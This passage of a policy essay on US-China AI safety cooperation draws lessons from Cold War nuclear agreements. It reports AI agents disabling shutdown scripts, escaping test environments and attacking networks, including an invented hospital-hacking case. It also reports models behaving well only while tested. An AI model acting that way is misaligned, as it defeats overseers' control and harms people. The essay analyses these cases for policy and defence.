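Nuclear accidents of this kind are rare, so there is little evidence of how well the agreement worked. In October 1986 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda. Gorbachev quickly informed President Reagan and assured him there was no danger of a launch or a nuclear explosion. Five months earlier, his government had been slow to admit the Chernobyl disaster. The agreement may explain the faster disclosure, but Gorbachev also had a summit with Reagan the following week, and the US Navy would probably have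 detected the fire anyway.

### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other at dangerously close range, and their aircraft flew low over each other's ships. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. A review of historian David Winkler's book on these incidents, from the US Air Force's Air University, describes a fear that young, inexperienced officers might start a confrontation between the superpowers.

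The US and Soviet navies agreed in May 1972 that their ships would keep clear of one another, signal what they were about to do, and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons. They also agreed to normally give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a protocol a year later also banned mock attacks on nonmilitary ships.

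Violations were unusually easy to see, because both navies were present at every incident and could photograph it. Complaints went through naval attachés, and delegations met once a year to discuss them. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) says the agreement succeeded partly because naval officers, rather than career diplomats, managed it on both sides. The officers were discussing situations they or their colleagues might face at sea.

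The meetings continued even when relations were bad. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials apparently considered canceling that year's review. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow might call a cancellation a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about Soviet violations. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), the Americans went to Moscow, raised their complaints and skipped the lavish social events. Mccurdy's *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea* (2021) reported that the American and Russian navies were still holding the annual review that year.

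Winkler finds that incidents became much rarer and less serious after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, but they didn't stop. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, reports a count of more than 300 since then between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The agreement prevented accidents better than deliberate confrontations. It applied only to the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately rammed two American warships in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed as its own, where the rules were unclear.

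### The laboratories after the Soviet collapse

In 1988 American and Soviet weapons scientists measured the force of nuclear tests at each other's sites to find out whether they could verify limits on testing. The contacts they made became more important after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Americans feared that unpaid guards and scientists would sell nuclear material to terrorists or hostile governments. The Russian laboratories also feared theft, and they had trouble paying their staff.

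From 1992 the two countries' laboratories worked together directly. American teams helped install equipment for guarding, measuring and tracking plutonium and uranium, and both sides shared unclassified physics. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recommends starting with basic science because it builds the trust that more sensitive work requires. Hecker is well informed but not neutral, since he ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchange.

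The exchange was part of a much larger American effort to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, usually called Nunn–Lugar after the two senators who proposed it. The Stimson Center credits that programme with eliminating more than 7,000 nuclear warheads and 387 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The programme achieved far more than the earlier agreements, but at a time when Russia badly needed the money and relations with Washington were unusually good. Russia ended most of the cooperation by the end of 2014, when it was richer and the two countries were rivals again.

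### When Washington refused

In 1982 Agnew, who had left Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Chinese specialists there expressed interest in PALs, the locks on nuclear weapons, and Agnew took their request for help back to Washington. Hecker reports that the Department of Energy refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This reason looks weak, because the treaty forbids helping countries that had not tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and China first tested one in 1964.

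People in authoritarian China's weapons programme wanted protection against unauthorised use so much that they asked a rival for it. Their request is some of the best historical evidence for the self-interest argument, though it is unclear whether China's top leaders knew about it.

The Clinton administration also decided not to share PALs with China in the early 1990s. Some officials feared that the technology would reveal too much about American weapons, according to a New York Times report that Lewis (2007) quotes in *No PALs For Paks*.

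The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the Soviet Union got help that others did not. He distinguishes between safety methods that a government can share in outline and those that reveal how a weapon works. An early permissive action link (PAL) was little more than a combination lock, and a rival's engineers could design their own once they had heard the idea. Engineers built later versions deep into the warhead's electrical system so that a thief couldn't easily bypass them. Explaining how to build these later versions reveals part of the weapon's design, and engineers have to pass on some of the practical know-how in person. Ding argues that governments share such methods only when their scientists have worked together long enough to know what they can safely reveal. The Americans had built that kind of relationship with the Russians by the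 mid-1990s, but they were only beginning to do so with the Chinese.

Hecker tried to speed this up. In October 1994 he took four colleagues to the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. His hosts talked openly, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, and wanted to cooperate on physics and weapons safety. That same week they tested an advanced warhead design at Lop Nur without telling him.

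The US government allowed much less cooperation than either group of scientists wanted. The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six parts of the government supervised it. Its main achievement was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of how to guard and track nuclear materials.

In 1999, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen designs of America's most advanced warheads. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but thought it had more likely used them to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel wanted a separate review of contacts between American and Chinese laboratories because those contacts might be valuable for safety and command. Instead, American officials discouraged contact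 and the Chinese government broke it off.

Both sides later wanted to start again. A Chinese general insisted that the US government first state in writing that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed their joint work. Cooperation with China's civilian institutes continued, for example to secure radioactive materials before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Meanwhile, Chinese weapons scientists were working with Russian ones, mostly on physics rather than safety. Refusing to cooperate therefore kept American secrets safer but didn't isolate China's weapons programme.

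Washington debated offering PALs to Pakistan after its nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of September 2001. Many government experts favoured the offer because they considered Pakistan's weapons among the most vulnerable to terrorists. State Department officials replied that American law and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it, and their argument was stronger this time because the treaty doesn't recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power. The Pakistanis also had doubts, because they suspected that American parts might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. The United States instead set aside more than $100 million between 2001 and 2007 for other help with nuclear security.

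### Why some of it worked

The successful agreements helped each government do something it already wanted to do. Soviet leaders did not want a colonel to be able to start a war, and admirals did not want to lose ships in reckless maneuvers, so they had little to gain by cheating. By contrast, Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons and broke the ban on them.

It also helped that a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. But a lock can make a government more willing to keep bombs ready for use. Kennedy's permissive action links (PALs), which locked warheads until a code was entered, made it less risky to station thousands of them in Europe. If China had received PALs in 1982, its leaders might have felt safer taking warheads out of central storage and putting them on missiles. The ruler in the worked example reasoned the same way when he chose to automate because control had become cheaper.

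Cooperation on basic science carries a similar risk. Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories train people and organise research than in particular secrets. China later rebuilt its weapons academy as a modern scientific laboratory, apparently on the American model. He sees this as proof of Chinese ability rather than theft, but a sceptic could reasonably reply that friendly contact helped a rival build better weapons.

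Recipients also needed to be able to check what they were getting. Soviet engineers could build their own locks from an American description, and each government had prepared or could inspect the tapes used at its end of the hotline. Pakistan would have needed to trust the United States much more to put American locks inside its warheads.

Regular meetings gave officers and scientists a reason to keep an arrangement going when their leaders were quarrelling. But the meetings were not enough to protect the laboratory exchange with China, which was only a few years old when the Cox committee reported. The naval agreement was in its eighth year when the crisis of 1980 came, and both navies could point to fewer collisions.

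### How AI differs from a warhead

A permissive action link (PAL) has to stop only people, because a warhead does nothing until someone sets it off. Its designers could test it once and rely on it for years. An AI agent, however, can interfere with the mechanism meant to stop it, as models did when they disabled their shutdown scripts. A method that controls this year's model may fail on next year's, so rivals who wanted to help each other would have to keep sharing control methods. They would also have to be careful about what they published, because AI models learn from public text. A detailed description of a safety test could help later models recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts.

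Kennedy could order locks for American warheads because his government owned them. Many of the best methods for controlling AI belong to companies, which have commercial reasons to keep them secret. A president who wanted to share these methods with China would first have to persuade the companies or find a legal way to compel them. But many AI researchers publish their work without waiting for any government. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. Since 2017, American papers on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most of these papers have no foreign co-authors.

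The superpowers could count each other's missile silos and bombers from space, but nobody can count the copies of an AI model. If the United States persuades Beijing to adopt a good method of controlling AI, the method will cover only the systems whose operators use it, whereas persuading Moscow to put a lock on every warhead would have covered the whole Soviet arsenal.

The hardest difference from the Cold War to overcome is that making AI more controllable usually makes it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. The method made models safer, but it also made them much better at following instructions, which helped turn them into popular products. Better control over AI agents would likewise make them more useful to companies, police forces and armies.

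Sharing can also expose secrets about other technologies. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon requires knowledge of those weapons, which no government wants to give a rival. And a dishonest partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides use.

### What carries over

The Cold War motive that applies best to AI is a government's desire to control its own systems. The Chinese specialists at Lop Nur wanted that control over nuclear weapons, and a government that uses AI agents in its ministries has similar reasons to want it over those agents. But Kennedy had decided to put locks on American weapons before his officials recommended locks to Moscow. American companies are in a weaker position to give advice because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when it was needed in September 2026.

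Ding's distinction also applies to AI. One laboratory could tell another that its agents had learned to disable a certain kind of off switch, and that moving the switch to a separate computer had solved the problem. This would be like describing an early PAL, because the other laboratory could build and test its own version without learning how the first one trains its models. Sharing the training methods that make an agent obedient would be more like explaining a modern PAL, because those methods are part of what makes the model capable.

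China would probably insist on building its own version anyway, because it already suspects that American chips may contain off switches and wouldn't trust American software designed to switch AI systems off. In July 2025 the CAC summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had proposed putting location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches.

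Regular contact between technicians is possible with AI too, but it would have to begin early and continue through spying scandals. Rivalry has derailed official cooperation between the United States and China even in nuclear security, where they jointly opened a training centre outside Beijing in 2016. In July 2026, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, helped bring experts from both countries to the centre for unofficial talks (NTI, 2026).

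Compliance with an AI agreement would be much harder to check than compliance with Cold War agreements. When two warships collided, both captains knew it had happened and whose ships were involved. But when an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the victim may not know where it came from, and its operator may not know that it has left the operator's systems. A government could then fail to report a dangerous incident without breaking its word, because it didn't know about the incident. A promise to report incidents, like the one made in 1971, would be useful for AI only if developers monitored their agents closely enough to detect them.

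## Choosing what to cooperate on and telling whether it works

The United States and China have already promised to tell each other about dangerous AI incidents. Their leaders have also agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons and, according to Washington, other major military decisions. These promises are very short, and the two governments sometimes describe them differently.

### What the two governments have agreed

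American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at a summit in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the public statements didn't include that commitment. An army could abide by the public statements while using AI to analyse radar data and recommend targets, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

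The Geneva talks didn't become a regular series. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI. The officials held it as part of their trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

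A few days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and an incident channel, an agreed line for telling each other about dangerous AI events. The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese State Council's English text:

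| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

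The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but Beijing then called it AI in its own statement. The discrepancy does little harm, but it is a reason to check American accounts of these meetings against Chinese ones.

Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it isn't clear what kind of notice each side would give. The definition matters because the two leaderships may have different events in mind. Bessent spoke of national security incidents. According to Xinhua's account of the White House talks, Xi told Trump that they should jointly prevent the abuse and malicious use of AI. A criminal's use of AI to attack a power station fits both descriptions, but an AI agent's escape from a laboratory without anyone's help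 may fit neither until the agent does serious damage.

The third understanding dates from 19 November 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes him as first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later only that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A ship that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but not the second.

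China's published account doesn't mention military decisions. In Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting, which the Chinese internet regulator republished, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but Xinhua doesn't connect it with AI. Xi may think that his general phrase covers weapons, or Bessent may have made a brief exchange sound firmer than it was. China's account of the 2024 summit did include the nuclear commitment, so Beijing is sometimes willing to publish such commitments. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms the understanding, other governments should treat it as an American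 description of a conversation.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

There seems to be no public report that the US-China AI dialogue has met. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible department, and Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, doesn't report that she named one. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, through which the two governments would share testing methods and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Officials may have met quietly, or the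 two governments may count the summit as the exchange they promised.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the tariff truce as topics for that meeting, but not AI. The G20 is unlikely to add much, because the United States has asked it not to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to have the central role, but its foreign ministry said in September that it was also ready to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua. Direct talks are therefore the only forum both governments currently accept.

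### Sorting topics by what they would give away

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to judge what those talks could safely cover. They ask of each area of safety research whether working on it with a rival would:

- advance what AI can do in general, including its dangerous abilities;
- improve the rival's AI more than one's own;
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in the power grid;
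- give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these questions to four areas:

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors see hardware and security systems; a hidden flaw lets a cheat pass | Less difficult |
| Protocols and good practice | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standards to suit their own companies | Less difficult |
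| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner uses it to build stronger models, or tampers with it | More difficult |
| Evaluation | Joint tests of what a model can do | Methods for drawing out a model's best work also improve it; some tests reveal secrets | More difficult |

Protocols are good candidates for cooperation because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Evaluation is a weaker candidate, partly because testers can learn from a good test how to get more out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

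These judgements cover whole areas, and the topics within an area can differ a lot. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could safely test the software that monitors and restrains AI, though testing the models themselves is more sensitive. They would also treat a test for false or biased answers very differently from a test of hacking. Negotiators should therefore ask the four questions about each proposed project.

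The size of the American lead matters too. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites an estimate that the gap in benchmark scores between the top American and Chinese models was only about 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. If that is right, American companies have fewer secrets that would help a Chinese rival catch up.

### Why the safest topic may not be worth much

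Bucknall and colleagues set out to compare risks rather than benefits, so a project can pass all four of their questions and still do nothing to keep AI under control.

On 27 November the website of the Chinese journal *Qiushi* repeated the journal's advice to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and to leave limits on autonomous weapons to a long-term dialogue. Joint flood forecasting would be useful and would reveal few secrets. But it would introduce meteorologists to each other, while the people who must react when an AI agent escapes work at AI laboratories and security agencies. The two leaders have also already agreed to set up an incident channel, so there is no need to spend years on weather projects before getting permission for one.

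A better procedure starts with the danger and considers the risks of sharing afterwards:

1. Name the event that the work should prevent or limit, such as an agent that escapes and attacks computers in the other country.
2. Ask whether each government would want the result even if the other one cheated.
3. Put Bucknall and colleagues' four questions to the specific project.
4. Ask whether the government receiving the help could test it without trusting the sender.
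5. Ask what a government could do to its own people with the result.

Matt Sheehan suggested some topics at the Brookings Institution in October, including how to build test environments that reliably contain a model. This topic does well on the criteria listed here. Both countries have had models get around such environments, and a better environment protects its owner whatever the rival does. A general design doesn't make a model more capable, and Chinese engineers could build and test their own version. The main risk is that a detailed plan would show hackers where to attack, so the two sides should exchange principles and known failures but keep the plans of their actual systems private.

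Joint tests of how well models can break into computers do much worse. They could reveal weaknesses in both countries' networks, and either side might use the results to choose a better weapon. Helping to train agents to follow orders fails on a different question, the last one on the list.

Others would choose topics by political difficulty. Dario Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that countries begin with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system. The alert system should come earlier, because two governments can exchange warnings before they can verify anything. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control is the wrong model for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data.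 He preferred standards, principles and guidelines, which are close to the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour.

### What inspectors could verify

Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made. An evaluator might try to find out what data a company used to train a model, while a verifier would confirm or refute that the company trained a particular model on a particular set of data. Verification is easier for rivals to accept because it can reveal less. For example, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so observers could see tanks without seeing everything else.

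None of the three US–China understandings would be easy to verify. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks exactly like one that doesn't, and a technician could change the setting in minutes. Inspectors in a nuclear command centre would see far more than any government would allow, and they still couldn't know what happened after they left.

Claims about computing power are more promising, because large training runs need many specialised chips in places that inspectors can visit. Bucknall and colleagues describe proposals for chips that would record how their owners use them. The methods are at an early stage and would have to resist tampering or come with other checks, such as spot checks on chip shipments. Even a perfect record would show only how much computing a company had done, not whether the resulting model obeys.

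Inspectors could test obedience directly by choosing a copy of an agent, giving it a long task and ordering it to stop halfway through. But a success would show only that the model obeyed in that test, and some models behave better when they notice they are being tested. Mathematical proof would be stronger evidence, but Bucknall and colleagues consider the existing methods inadequate for language models and for complex agents that interact with people.

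The two countries can still work on verification before they have an agreement to verify. Each is more likely to trust a method that its own engineers helped to design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest doing the work in the open and paying outsiders who find weaknesses, in case one partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Developing these methods would take years, so governments that wait until they want a treaty would have to sign it without a way to check compliance.

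### One incident and one message

The incident channel needs much less agreement, but somebody has to decide what goes into a message. In an invented case, a Chinese company is testing how well its new agent can hack. The agent breaks out of the test environment, rents servers in Virginia through a stolen account, and starts breaking into American hospital networks to collect passwords. The company notices three hours later and shuts down the copy it can find.

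American officials see an attack on hospitals by a system that they trace to China. They don't know whether it is a crime, an accident or the start of something worse. A useful message would tell them:

- when the agent escaped, and when the company noticed;
- that no Chinese official ordered the attack;
- whether the agent is still running, and whether other copies might be;
- the network addresses, stolen accounts and software flaws it has used, so that hospitals can block it;
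- what the agent was trying to do, as far as its developers can tell;
- what China wants the Americans to do, such as switch off the rented servers and keep their records;
- what the Chinese side still doesn't know, and when it will write again.

The message doesn't need to include the model, the company's training method or the test design. The software flaws are harder to share. If the agent found a previously unknown one, American hospitals would need to hear of it immediately, but intelligence agencies in both countries would want to use it. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker, so Beijing would have to decide in advance whether its own desk may do so.

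### Who sends it, and how quickly

The company would have to tell its government, which would have to tell the other government, which would have to tell the hospitals. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, most Chinese network operators must report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and these rules might cover this case. California's AI safety law generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If the countries were reversed, Washington might therefore learn of the incident much later than Beijing would in this case.

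Neither government has said who would staff its end. The department that Mao Ning declined to name may be the commerce ministry, since trade officials have led the talks so far. Trade officials are a poor choice to handle an emergency call about an AI agent loose in a hospital network. Each desk needs people who understand the technical details and can reach the laboratories directly, as the staff of the nuclear risk reduction centres can reach each other at any hour.

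In September, China and the United States also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a Chinese naval drone stopped obeying its operators near an American ship, officers would presumably use this military line, while the company that built the drone's software might use the civilian one. The offices running the two lines should agree beforehand which message is authoritative, so that Washington doesn't receive two different accounts.

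Reporting quickly will be hardest for an official in an authoritarian government, who has good reason not to tell a foreign power about a Chinese failure without approval from above. By the time the security ministry, the army and a Politburo member have approved the text, the agent may have been in the hospitals for days. The leadership could solve this by giving the desk standing permission to send the time, the network addresses and a statement that nobody ordered the attack, all within an hour, and leave the rest for later. Kyle Chan of Brookings said a "green light from the top" in China mattered even for starting the dialogue, and it would matter more for a message like this.

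### Why a government might say nothing

A government may not know that the agent has escaped, and one that does know has reasons to keep quiet. An admission could bring sanctions, lawsuits or tighter chip controls, and it would reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Officials may also worry that the agent belongs to their own intelligence service and that an honest message would expose a spying operation.

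Some invented numbers show what could change its mind. Suppose reporting the incident costs the government 10 in embarrassment and penalties. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless the other side traces the attack, in which case it pays 30, because it now looks like an aggressor or a liar. It gains by staying silent whenever

(chance of being traced) × 30 < 10

which means whenever that chance is below one in three. Better forensic work would raise the chance of tracing. The other remedy is to make honesty cheaper. If both countries promised not to punish accidents that the other side reported promptly, and this cut the cost of reporting to 4, silence would pay only when the chance was below about 13%.

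American aviation does something similar. Pilots who report their own accidental violations to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. It would be much harder to persuade Congress to treat a Chinese company so gently after an attack on hospitals. A promise might be realistic if it covered only government action, and only for first incidents that cause no deaths.

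A government could also abuse the channel by hacking a target deliberately and then reporting it as an accident. The recipient can partly check such a report by seeing whether the attack stops when the sender says it has switched the agent off, whether the addresses in the message match its own records, and whether the reported accidents keep happening at targets valuable to the sender, such as companies that make fighter aircraft.

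Chan suggested beginning with "selective sharing" of limited information, including information that is already public. Each country could start with an incident that is already known. American officials could explain how OpenAI's models came to break into Hugging Face, and Chinese officials could explain how Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British test environment. Both desks would also find out whether they use words such as "escape" and "shut down" in the same way.

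### Helping a ruler to control his own people

The most serious objection to this cooperation is that it could harm people who have no say in it. Better control methods make AI do what its operators want. If the operator is an interior ministry, foreign researchers may be helping it build a police force that never refuses an order.

Foreign help that makes AI systems easier to control can lead a ruler to replace his human enforcers with them, as in the worked example. He might then be impossible to overthrow, because he would no longer depend on informers who can lie and soldiers who might refuse to fire.

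Defenders of cooperation can reply that the ruler will automate anyway. Chinese authorities are already deploying AI agents across the government without American help, so better control would mainly reduce accidents. This argument is good for censorship and office work but weaker for soldiers and riot police, whom China hasn't replaced with machines but might if agents were more reliable.

They can also point out that refusing to help withholds little, because Chinese laboratories can read published research. This argument is weaker for the practical knowledge needed to make a powerful agent dependable.

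Another reply is that citizens of a dictatorship don't benefit from an AI that nobody controls. They live closest to the police computers and power stations that might fail, and a system that overthrew their ruler would have no particular reason to free them. This will be decisive for someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, but not for someone who considers that unlikely and permanent dictatorship quite likely. Negotiators shouldn't expect to settle the disagreement, because it is partly about values and partly about probabilities that nobody can yet measure.

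Outsiders can reduce the conflict by warning a ruler that the technology is more dangerous than he thought, instead of giving him methods that make it safer to use. The ruler in the worked example keeps his human enforcers if the uncontrolled risk is above about 7.4% a year. If he believes the risk is 5% and foreign researchers show him that it is 8%, he keeps the enforcers. If he has already automated because he thought the risk was only 0.5%, and learns that it is 5%, he starts paying for control and brings the risk down to 1%. In both cases, the warning makes outsiders safer without giving him a better tool.

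Several safeguards follow from this:

- Share evidence of danger freely, such as tests in which models disabled their off switches.
- Prefer methods for stopping an agent to methods for training it to carry out orders.
- Favour designs in which several people must approve any change to what an agent may do, which would make it harder for one leader to take sole command.
- Work with universities and civilian laboratories, and check their links to the police and army.
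- Ask for state systems to face the same tests as commercial ones.

Each of these safeguards has gaps. A method for stopping AI agents also makes a police chief more willing to buy them, and a university can pass on what it learns. Party leaders might welcome the rule requiring several approvals because it protects them from one another, but they would probably refuse to let foreigners check whether the police follow it. Chinese researchers could fairly ask for the same safeguards in return, because American agencies can also use obedient AI against the public.

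This objection applies least to incident messages, common definitions and research on verification, which do little to make an agent more obedient. Joint work on training does the most to make an agent obedient, so governments that care about the people under an authoritarian ruler should leave it out.

### Signs that an agreement is working

The speakers at Brookings hoped that the first November meeting would produce two things: a structured, continuing dialogue, and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible. An outsider can look for more specific evidence:

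| What to look at | A sign that it works | A sign that it is hollow |
|---|---|---|
| The desk | Technical staff answer unannounced test messages at night | Nobody will say who staffs it |
| The definition | Both governments publish the same definition of an incident | Each decides for itself after the event |
| The messages | A government reports its own side's failure before journalists do | Each side reports only the other's failures |
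| Rules at home | Companies must tell the desk within hours | Companies tell it if they wish |
| The meetings | They continue after new sanctions or a spying case | Either side cancels them at the first quarrel |
| Public accounts | Both governments describe the same commitments | Only one mentions the important one |

A government's report of its own failure would be the best of these signs, because a government that wanted only good publicity wouldn't send something so embarrassing. A joint statement about human control is much weaker evidence, since neither leader gives anything up by signing it.

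Outsiders won't normally see the messages, so they can't tell whether a quiet channel means that nothing has gone wrong or that nobody is using it. The two governments could publish a yearly count of the incidents they exchanged messages about, without any details. Suppose journalists and security companies find eight serious incidents that crossed the border in a year, and the two desks exchanged messages about only one of them. The channel would then be mostly for show, whatever officials said about it. If the desks had exchanged messages about six, it would be working well.

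By early December 2026, the visible signs were mostly poor. The two governments had published no definition and named no staff, nobody had reported a November meeting, and only the American side had mentioned military decisions. But the agreement was ten weeks old. The 1963 hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, even though it covered a telegraph line whose purpose everyone understood. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis comes, and ten weeks is too short to form one.

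The Miami summit could be an early test of the AI dialogue even if the leaders never discuss AI there. Bessent and He have led the talks on both tariffs and AI, so a quarrel over the tariff truce could easily stop both. If the trade talks go badly and officials still meet about AI in January, the AI dialogue doesn't depend entirely on trade. The two governments could make it more likely to last by assigning it to officials who don't also negotiate trade.
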